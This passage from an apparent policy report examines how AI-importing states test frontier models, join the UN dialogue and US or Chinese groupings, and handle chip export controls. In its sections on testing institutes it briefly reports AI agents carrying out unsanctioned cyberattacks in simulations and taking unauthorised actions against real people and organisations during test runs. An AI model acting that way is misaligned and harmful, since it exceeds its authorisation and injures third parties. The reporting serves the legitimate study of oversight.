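Lock-in is not inevitable, and some of Caffarra's own evidence suggests this. Caffarra argues that Europe does not need the latest American models because open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap and are spreading in Europe. If those models are good enough for a factory's welding line, the factory has an alternative, and its American vendor has to offer decent terms. There are also more frontier developers than app stores, so competition between American vendors would keep prices down. That competition would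 not help if Washington restricted them all at once.

A company that can move its data and software to another model keeps most of the advantage Leicht describes, while one that cannot ends up in the position Caffarra predicts. Portability matters more than the first vendor's nationality, and the EU could make portability a condition of public support for industrial AI.

The outcome also affects how strictly the EU can enforce its safety rules. In 2025, executives at Airbus and BNP Paribas asked the EU to pause those rules, though few European companies then depended on any particular model. A carmaker whose assembly lines depended on one model would have far more to lose if the AI Office ordered that model withdrawn, and would press the Commission not to do so.

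## Who gets to test the models

The EU's AI Office has to find out what a model can do before it can order the developer to fix or withdraw it. Any government enforcing a safety rule has the same problem, and it usually needs the developer's help if the model is closed. Several importing states have set up public institutes that test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A vendor can deny these institutes access as easily as it can deny a government customer such as a tax office, and it loses less revenue by doing so.

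### What testers need

Early access is probably the most valuable thing a developer can give an institute, because a report that arrives after a model's release cannot delay or change it. Testers also need a version with the safeguards off, to learn what the model would do for somebody who got past them. A public model's filters block many dangerous requests, so testing that version mostly measures the filters. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards disabled, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

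Information about training helps testers interpret a score, because a model trained on the test problems will look more capable than it is. Usually only the developer can check whether this happened. An institute must also be free to publish its findings so that it can warn others. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help an attacker, such as test data on chemical weapons, according to the summary of its paper in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

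Testers also have to be able to repeat their work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects, all of which ran on grants, free computing credits or other temporary resources. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, as the paper acknowledges, because it counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

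The law guarantees governments very little access to models for testing. In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but the AI Act doesn't give it a fixed period to test a model before launch. The Office must also protect trade secrets, which limits what it can publish. Britain, Japan and Canada test the models that companies agree to submit.

American testing is also formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly rules out a licensing system, according to Brookings. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has separate agreements with five developers. But an American company that refused its government would still have to deal with officials who can block its exports, as they blocked Anthropic's ten days after the order, whereas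 refusing the British institute carries no comparable risk.

### Four institutes compared

Britain has unusually close access to frontier models for a state without a frontier developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart before their release in 2024, and has since signed partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has also stress-tested the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

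The institute sometimes publishes results that reflect badly on its suppliers. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Its dependence on these companies has evidently not stopped it from publishing such results, although outsiders cannot see what it chose to leave out.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but it is still building the expertise to use them. The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. The power to punish a vendor does not by itself bring early access to the vendor's best model. ENISA spent months negotiating before it began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

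India's AI Safety Institute has no legal powers and no record of testing unreleased frontier models. CERT-In, the Indian body with the most notable access, uses Mythos to search Indian software for flaws, not to test whether Mythos is safe. India's 2025 guidelines do, however, propose testing whether people can stop or override an AI system, which very few official texts outside the EU do.

Singapore has specialised in testing methods. Its government publishes AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit that names specific technical attacks, and its AI safety institute runs tests in many languages on its own platform. With South Korea's institute, it gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks and checked whether they leaked data. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* reports that agents sometimes completed a task correctly but still mishandled the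 data, so scoring only the finished work would have missed the problem.

| | Britain | European Union | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis of access** | Agreements with companies | AI Act | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary cooperation |
| **Power to act on results** | None | Can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer | None | None |
| **International network** | Member, coordinator in 2026 | Member | Not a member | Member, led parts of the joint tests |
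| **Main asset** | Experience with unreleased models | Legal power over a large market | Knowledge of Indian languages | Multilingual testing tools |

### The international network

Ten governments and institutions formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement*, they promised "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". India had no institute at the time, and it has not joined since.

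The network published three joint tests in its first nine months. Britain, Singapore and the United States ran a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led members in testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore ran the tests for ten languages on its own platform and wrote the marking guide, while Kenyan staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers.

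The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and the United States did not take part. The Singapore-led work used two models as agents and two others as judges, in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the members wanted to improve their methods more than to rate the models.

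Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in all three tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models. In the third test, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the reports, Singapore ran them. Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running a model in any of the tests, so money alone does not explain who does what. The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role.

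The third test's most useful result for importing states was that using one model to mark another's transcripts worked least well in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Testers often use this method because marking thousands of transcripts by hand is expensive. A government that relies on cheap automated tests would get its least trustworthy results in languages that hundreds of millions of Indians speak, and no Indian institute took part to catch the mistakes. Importing states therefore have another reason to help design the tests, and some expertise to offer, since a laboratory in California needs Hindi speakers to check its Hindi results.

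As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint test. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CAISI (2026), which hosted the meeting, said the emerging consensus reflected many of its own efforts and promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

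Washington's dislike of safety talk probably contributed to the new name. But Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name ten months earlier, and members of any technical body might prefer to work on measurement. The members finished their first best-practice guide in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It advises testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. This advice is useful, but only to an institute that already has a model to test.

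### What twenty jurisdictions require

In an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues found that governments without a frontier developer have rarely made testing compulsory. They searched official sources in twenty jurisdictions for rules about general-purpose models and found 101 relevant documents. They read these in full and recorded each provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they noted who has the duty, when it applies, and whether it is binding law, guidance, strategy or a bill. They also recorded completed searches that found nothing, and outside experts checked every country's results.

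Across all four subjects, 22% of provisions are in binding law, but the share is much lower for evaluation. The study found 136 provisions on evaluation in sixteen jurisdictions, and only six are binding. Companies most often assess themselves, which 90 provisions allow or require, while 30 allow an independent tester. Most texts that call for safety testing do not define what counts as a pass. Only two call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which matters most for biological weapons.

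The study's overall conclusion is that only the EU obliges developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings also list Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act as a binding provision that applies to the company that built the model. South Korea is therefore at least a partial exception. Unlike the EU's rules, however, its Act does not name any catastrophic risk, such as loss of control.

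The study's categories come partly from the AI Act, which favours the EU, and it excludes defence and national security, where governments may have stricter rules that they do not publish. It also describes what the texts require, not what companies do. One expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

There is little evidence that dependence on foreign vendors explains this lack of binding duties. Kenya and Nigeria can hardly do without foreign models, yet they are drafting strict duties. Chile also has a bill that would bind developers, and the obstacles to it are domestic. Two Chilean experts doubted that it would pass in its present form, because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. One added that universities, companies and civil society had all opposed the text at public hearings. Another expert attributed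 Canada's reluctance to a wish to help companies commercialise AI.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. If the British institute discovered that a model could help someone make a bioweapon, it could tell ministers, the developer and the public, but not stop the release.

### Kimi K3 and open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control who tests it. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities on 23 July, so they tested it while it was available only through hosted services.

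The two institutes measured how far K3 could get with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The strongest closed models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, but K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows only that K3 can break into small, badly protected systems once somebody has given it a way in.

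CAISI (2026) explains that the testers ran only some of the tests because of how K3 was hosted, so K3's overall score has a wide margin of error. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, so the scores do not reflect what ordinary customers can get those models to do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal with no special access, the practical gap between K3 and the American models may be smaller than the gap in their scores.

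Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that others can now run K3 on their own machines. An institute in Nairobi or New Delhi can test the model without asking Moonshot, study its internals, repeat the test next year and publish what it likes. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, so running it requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. A government can easily afford that, but many university teams cannot.

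This freedom to test open models comes too late to prevent a release, and a tester who finds a danger can only warn people. Testers also don't see the training data unless the developer shares it. Testing open models reveals little about the newest closed ones. In July, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

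### Testing skill as leverage

Britain has gained some influence from testing. After UK AISI evaluated Mythos Preview in April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain and Germany then issued a joint statement on AI safety and security, and the British and Australian institutes deepened an existing partnership. The institute also publishes its testing software, so its methods probably spread beyond the countries it has agreements with.

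A state can influence other importers without having leverage over vendors. Developers benefit when a skilled outsider finds their model's flaws before an attacker does, but they can get much of this help from CAISI or private firms. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but Britain was still not exempted from the June order.

A clearer setback came in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist or, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) put it, that only Washington would review frontier AI.

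Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, and it may have had ordinary reasons. Four weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed that AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 cyber test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. A developer might hesitate to send its next model to a laboratory that had just had such an accident, although Anthropic's own tests had gone wrong in a similar way. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so American companies did not all make the same choice.

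Analysts disagree about how long Britain's access will last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called it "unserious" to base a British AI strategy on the AI Security Institute for more than two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a British-led network that needs early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, saw a loss of access as bad for safety as well as for Britain, because the AI Security Institute has more overall capacity than CAISI.

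If vendors stopped cooperating altogether, the institute could still test open-weight models, and public models after launch. It could not test models like Mythos, which only approved partners may use. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, a test of today's best closed model shows roughly what anyone will be able to download by next spring or summer. Without that early warning, British defenders would have less time to prepare, or would have to trust a summary from Washington. The staff's experience would also go out of date quickly.

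Parliament could make access a legal duty. In August the government kept open the option of compulsory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release. Access would then no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but a developer could respond by launching late in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the EU. Companies may also show their unreleased models to the AI Security Institute partly because it cannot punish them, and they might share less with a regulator.

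Britain might do better to combine its testing skill with the EU's legal power. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to evaluate models. If the AI Office accepted British results as part of its own checks, vendors would have a commercial reason to give the British institute access, because one test would satisfy both bodies. A vendor that withdrew access would lose that saving in work. Singapore or India could offer the same for Asian languages.

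## The UN dialogue and the groupings led by Washington and Beijing

Most governments have no institute that could test a frontier model and no market big enough to let them demand access to one, but they all have a seat at the United Nations. In July 2026 the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where ministers from dozens of importing states said what they wanted. In the weeks around it, Washington and Beijing each signed up members for its own AI grouping. Unlike the UN, the two producer states can offer chips, models and investment.

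### The Dialogue and its scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, along with an international scientific panel. Despite this consensus, at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch, the United States strongly opposed every multilateral effort to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

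The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. Governments, companies and campaigners exchange views, and two co-chairs write a summary. Brookings notes that the General Assembly has so far approved only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that they included more than 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, puts the number of countries at over 170 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

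The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel offers governments with no testers of their own an account of AI's risks that comes from neither their vendors nor their vendors' governments. But it reviews research and does not test new models itself.

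### The ranking from 1,500 submissions

Before the session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Because nearly all governments import their frontier AI, this is in effect the importing states' ranking, and it is some evidence against the expectation that those states will push for strict rules.

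The OECD (2026), a body of mostly rich countries, answered a consultation form that let respondents choose up to four priorities for urgent action from seven themes in the General Assembly's resolution. The ranking of themes probably reflects how many respondents in each group chose each one. ITU published the order but not the counts, and did not say how many governments replied.

ITU's announcement that capacity-building came first does not show how many governments ticked safety, since a government could tick both. If 60 governments replied and 50 ticked capacity-building, ITU could have used the same words whether 48 or only ten ticked safety.

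The themes are broad too. The United Nations lists high-performance computing, skills and access to AI applications under capacity gaps, while the safety theme covers any work on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. A charity worried about chatbots that harm children and a researcher worried about loss of control would have chosen the same theme. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the most. Respondents chose to take part, so their ranking does not represent public opinion.

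The ranking therefore suggests only that governments wanted help with capacity at least slightly more often than they wanted work on safety. It is weak evidence against the prediction that importing states ask for stricter rules, because governments used the form to say what was urgent, not how strict rules should be. Counts by country would be much more useful because they would show whether the governments most dependent on foreign vendors were the ones that left safety out.

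### What ministers asked for

The speeches clarify what governments meant by capacity. (The UN transcribed them with speech-recognition software, so quotations are approximate.) Indonesia's communications minister called her position "capacity before compliance", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She asked for access to cloud services and computing power, and said that a single set of rules for all countries would be neither realistic nor fair. Malawi's minister said that governing AI well takes computing power, expertise and stable electricity. Malawi lacks these but has to meet the same standards as everyone else, the minister said, so it must accept "unacceptable risks or be left behind".

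Lesotho's deputy prime minister explicitly linked capacity to safety on the first day, saying in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* that countries without skills and institutions cannot regulate AI effectively. On this view, even a government that cares a great deal about safety has to build capacity first, because a treaty that lets it object to a dangerous model is of little use if its ministry can't tell whether the model is dangerous.

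Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and asked for technology transfer and voluntary finance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would soon propose a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the idea. Neither the American nor the Chinese speaker mentioned the fund.

Poorer states once got a bargain of this kind over the ozone layer. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and China and India then joined. They had leverage because their growing production could have cancelled out other countries' cuts. Malawi could not do comparable damage by staying out of an AI safety regime, but a state that rented large data centres to anyone might do so. The Gulf states and Kazakhstan would therefore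 be better placed to demand money for compliance.

Some importing states asked for strict rules. Eswatini's prime minister called voluntary principles insufficient and wanted enforceable rules that could be audited. Bahrain's minister said the kingdom was leading exploratory work with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, on a study for a global treaty on AI risks. In the same speech, he said Bahrain had moved about 85% of government workloads to the cloud and hosts Amazon's first cloud region in the Middle East. Bahrain's reliance on an American company has evidently not stopped it from raising the idea of a treaty, but it has not got beyond preparing a study, which gives Washington little to object to.

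Dependence on foreign vendors is only one explanation for the ministers' requests. Most of the ministers run communications or digital ministries, which are responsible for expanding networks and skills. An interior minister might have talked more about fraud. A country with unreliable electricity would also want investment regardless of who made its AI models.

### The American and EU statements

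Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States. She said that industry, unlike government, understood where AI was heading, and called voluntary cooperation between them "the only AI security approach agile enough" to avoid stifling innovation. This was hard to reconcile with the June order, a compulsory measure that the Commerce Department had withdrawn only a week earlier. Strickland also offered partner countries the full American AI stack.

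Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU and its members. The EU wanted the discussions to start from independent science, to avoid a race to the bottom in which developers pursue advances at any cost. Viola said the EU's rules intervene only when risks are too high and that Europeans "don't know everything". He offered to share the EU's experience but did not propose a treaty or ask others to copy the AI Act.

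The co-chairs afterwards listed four areas of emerging agreement, which appear in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills affect who can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights matter throughout a system's life, and children in particular need protection.
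- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

One of the Dialogue's four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but none of these points is about testing or controlling advanced models. The co-chairs were looking for common ground, and the American and EU speeches suggest there was little on that subject. Aneja and Gupta are more critical, arguing that the organisers assumed more access to AI was desirable and that speakers seldom said which companies or governments were responsible for the harms under discussion. Importing governments also had reason to avoid assigning responsibility, since many of them are promoting the same products.

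### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. India joined in February 2026. Ten more partners joined at a second summit on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed the joint statement on AI opportunity, which favours a pro-growth approach. At least 11 of them must therefore have signed without belonging to Pax Silica. Supporting Washington's language on regulation was evidently easier than joining its supply-chain group, or at least open to more countries.

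Members of Pax Silica get few concrete benefits. The State Department has invited bids for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, for a system that would verify and speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Such a system might one day help a safety regime find out where large numbers of chips are going, but the United States would direct this one. At a Brookings discussion in July, several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. They also reported that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the hold on Fable 5.

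The ten new partners joined while the June order was still in force, so the order did not deter them. The timing is only weak evidence that the cut-off pushed importing states closer to Washington, because governments usually arrange such accessions in advance.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later, less than two weeks after the Geneva session. Chinese officials present it as open to all, in contrast to an exclusive American club, and want it to help countries build their own AI industries. The Brookings participants were unimpressed, noting that it had few high-level signatories, mostly from large emerging economies, with no Western states and few African ones. They also saw no clear commitments.

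The shortage of African members is surprising, because several African ministers had just asked in Geneva for the kind of help China says it provides. Their governments may have seen nothing definite to sign up for. Another explanation is that China's most useful contribution is its open-weight models, which any government can use without joining.

Some safety proposals come from the Chinese side. In July, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool organisations' methods for evaluating models. Zambia, speaking for a group on AI capacity-building that it and China started, asked governments to share risk-assessment tools and safety-test data. Both proposals would benefit an importing state without a testing institute. The group also urged states not to take unilateral economic measures that break international law, which is how Beijing usually describes American export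 controls.

| State | Grouping | Main request in Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Pax Silica | Shared evidence and principles, with support for countries that need expertise |
| Chile | Pax Silica | Common rules for trial sites where AI can be tested |
| Costa Rica | Pax Silica | Ability to assess risks and influence international standards |
| El Salvador | Pax Silica | Governance that promotes innovation and trust |
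| Germany | Pax Silica | Safety built into AI from the start |
| India | Pax Silica | Closing capacity gaps so that the global South can take part |
| Netherlands | Pax Silica | National frameworks that can work together |
| Pakistan | WAICO | A say in writing the rules, open models and shared computing |
| Kazakhstan | Both | Compatible approaches to safety, data protection and transparency |

Argentina, Greece, Panama and the EU also joined Pax Silica in June, and Russia was among WAICO's founders.

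### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

In Geneva, China's industry minister said that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had made AI much cheaper to adopt. Brookings' participants largely agreed, saying that China had built more capacity abroad through model releases than through diplomacy. They also said that some companies were turning to Chinese models, or mixing them with American ones, where the American products were too expensive or hard to get.

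A downloaded Chinese model improves an importing state's fallback even if nobody uses the model. In the hypothetical bargain, it moves a locked-in importer closer to the position of the importer with a mediocre alternative. This works only if the state's threat to switch is believable, which requires machines and staff ready to run the model. India could manage this for many services, but Malawi mostly could not because its electricity is unreliable. The states with the worst fallbacks therefore gain least from free models.

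A state that adopts a Chinese model also remains dependent in other ways. It will probably run the model on American chips, and it has no guarantee of getting the next version. The Brookings participants noticed Chinese companies moving to staged releases under commercial pressure. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice between closed American systems and open Chinese ones as difficult, partly because it raises questions of safety and technical capacity.

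Having open models to fall back on may also weaken importing states' interest in restricting the release of dangerous models. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the obvious precaution would be to stop its developer from publishing the weights. But Lesotho, Pakistan and Qatar all called for open models in Geneva, and Lesotho's deputy prime minister said that openness could reduce dependency. A government that relies on future Chinese releases to secure its supply of AI has a reason to resist limits on them, even without pressure from Beijing. Namibia's minister wanted open models that did not compromise safety, but did not say when a model becomes too dangerous to publish, which would be the hard part of any agreement.

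### Kazakhstan as a "swing country"

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks later. Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls Kazakhstan a rare example of a country trying to bridge the two blocs. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity. Earlier in 2026, its government signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley" that it hopes will have at least a gigawatt of AI computing. Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

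Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that the rivalry gives power to such "swing countries". Beijing has to court them to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. If so, they should have more leverage over Beijing than over Washington, which needs them less.

Kazakhstan's experience does not yet prove that it gained from playing both sides. Chinese investment reached a record high before Kazakhstan joined either grouping, and the figure covers the whole economy. Cheap power and minerals could explain the Nvidia deal even without the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Better evidence would be a concession, such as chips with fewer conditions, that Kazakhstan won and a similar country aligned with one side did not.

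Washington may also make Kazakhstan choose. Fortune reports that the State Department has warned that a country does not count as a trusted partner if it is also "substantively engaging" in projects built on a rival vision of advanced AI. That wording lets Washington tolerate a signature, but American chip rules are less flexible. Kazakhstan can belong to both groupings, but under the November rule on remote access it would struggle to rent the same Nvidia chips to both sides. The former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova described the country's position as "very precarious".

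Belonging to both groupings probably affects what Kazakhstan wants from AI governance. A state that buys from both suppliers does best when their rules are compatible, and Kazakhstan's minister asked for this in Geneva. But compatible rules need not be strict, and he did not ask either supplier to test its models or limit what they can do.

### Does a supplier's view of governance come with its technology?

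Many observers doubt that states can import the technology and ignore the politics. Aneja and Gupta argue that American policy often shapes the positions of smaller or closely aligned countries. Experts cited by Fortune think states may eventually have to pick a side.

El Salvador comes closest to supporting this view. Its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, and its vice president told the meeting that joining Pax Silica and signing the statement on AI opportunity showed a commitment to "open, responsible, and innovation-oriented governance". El Salvador thus made its membership of an American supply-chain group part of its position on AI governance at the UN. But it had already passed a law to promote AI and set up an agency with what the vice president called a pro-innovation vision. It may have joined Pax Silica because it already agreed with Washington, in which case dependence on its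 supplier did not shape its position.

Other new members sounded quite different. Less than two weeks after Costa Rica joined, its minister complained that a few countries design AI and set its standards while others barely have access to imported systems. According to Chatham House, Costa Rica also suggested a minimum level of interoperability by 2027, meaning comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests that work in many languages. That would be a useful start on a safety regime. Germany, another new member, announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI. The EU also joined in June, and five weeks later its AI Office gained the power to fine American developers.

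The UAE's position is harder to explain away by its size, because it wanted something specific from Washington. Before the Dialogue, it aligned itself with a statement by the G77 and China, according to the UAE Mission to the UN. On 6 July, its AI minister said in Geneva that institutions like the UN could be the custodians of AI's future, an idea the Trump administration rejects. Washington still moved the UAE into its favoured group for chip exports four days later.

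## Chipmaking machines: the Netherlands and Japan

The Netherlands and Japan import their frontier models, but American AI companies depend on Dutch and Japanese machines, because nobody can make the most advanced chips without them. If any importing states have leverage over Washington, these two should. Since 2022 the United States has pressed both to stop selling some of the machines to China. It also limits who may own advanced chips, including buyers in the Gulf states, but these talks were about who may make them. The outcome matters for safety because a country that makes its own chips can train a dangerous model without a foreign vendor's consent, although the governments argued mostly about military rivalry and trade.

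### What chip factories buy

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting light through or off a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. A light-sensitive coating on the wafer, called photoresist, hardens or softens where the light lands, so that a corrosive chemical can then etch the pattern. Smaller circuits require shorter wavelengths. ASML's immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres and can produce chips down to the "7-nanometre" generation, roughly that of Huawei's AI chips. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and are needed to make Nvidia's best chips. Nikon of Japan also sells immersion machines, but only ASML makes EUV machines, about 70 a year.

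In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan explains why nobody has copied the Dutch machines. They produce light by using a laser to heat droplets of tin to 220,000°C, 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines direct it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make.

Japanese companies dominate other steps. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that coats wafers with photoresist for EUV, Lasertec makes the machines that inspect EUV masks, and Japanese chemical firms make most of the world's photoresist.

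ASML's monopoly is partly American in origin. In the late 1990s it joined a consortium that Intel had set up to continue the US government's EUV research, while tensions between the US and Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML got a licence to use the American technology, then bought the leading American lithography company. Today a subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, and another in California makes tools that find defects. ASML could not build its best machines without American parts and patents.

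### How a Dutch machine comes under American law

US export law covers goods that leave the United States and American goods anywhere in the world. It can also cover a machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands and ships to Shanghai. To find out whether it does, a company lawyer would work through these questions:

1. **How much of the machine is American?** A foreign machine bound for China normally comes under US law if American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The Commerce Department can cut that share to zero for a particular kind of machine, and a single American part is then enough.
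2. **Did American technology help to make it?** Under a foreign direct product rule, US law can cover a machine with no American parts if its maker used American technology or software, or a factory that depends on them.
3. **Does the rule name this machine and this buyer?** Each rule applies only to listed products and to certain countries or companies.
4. **Does the exporting country have an exemption?** Washington usually gives one to allies whose own controls match.

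If the law applies and there is no exemption, the Dutch seller needs an American licence. A seller that ships without one risks fines and losing its American suppliers.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the law to more foreign equipment, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. The new rules cover listed machines that contain even one chip from a factory using American technology. Nearly every chip comes from such a factory, so ASML would still be subject to US law if it replaced the light source.

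### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The Netherlands had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Washington then asked it to restrict the most advanced immersion machines too. Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said in November 2022 that the United States could not simply impose this, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in January 2023, and later that month the two governments reached an unpublished deal. Japan reached a similar understanding with Washington at about the same time.

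| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for 11 types of American chipmaking tools |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's three most precise immersion machines |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | United States | American licences for older ASML immersion machines going to advanced factories |
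| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for the same older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Wider direct product rules, with direct exports from the Netherlands and Japan exempt |

In October 2023 Washington began requiring ASML to get an American licence to send older machines such as the NXT:1980i to advanced Chinese factories if the machines contained any American parts. Eleven months later the Netherlands required its own licence, and the American requirement lapsed. Dutch officials could again decide on each sale, but Washington had determined which sales needed a licence.

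The Dutch also wanted American companies to share the cost. They had long complained that American etching and deposition machines helped Chinese factories manage without EUV. The October 2022 controls, which a US official called a "down payment", covered such machines and hurt American toolmakers, especially Lam Research, before any Dutch company lost a sale.

The Dutch government also gave ASML more time by issuing new licences in September 2023 that let it keep shipping until January 2024. Chinese buyers reportedly received 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. After American complaints, the Dutch revoked the licences for the two newest models in January 2024. Even so, China accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales that year, presumably mostly of older models.

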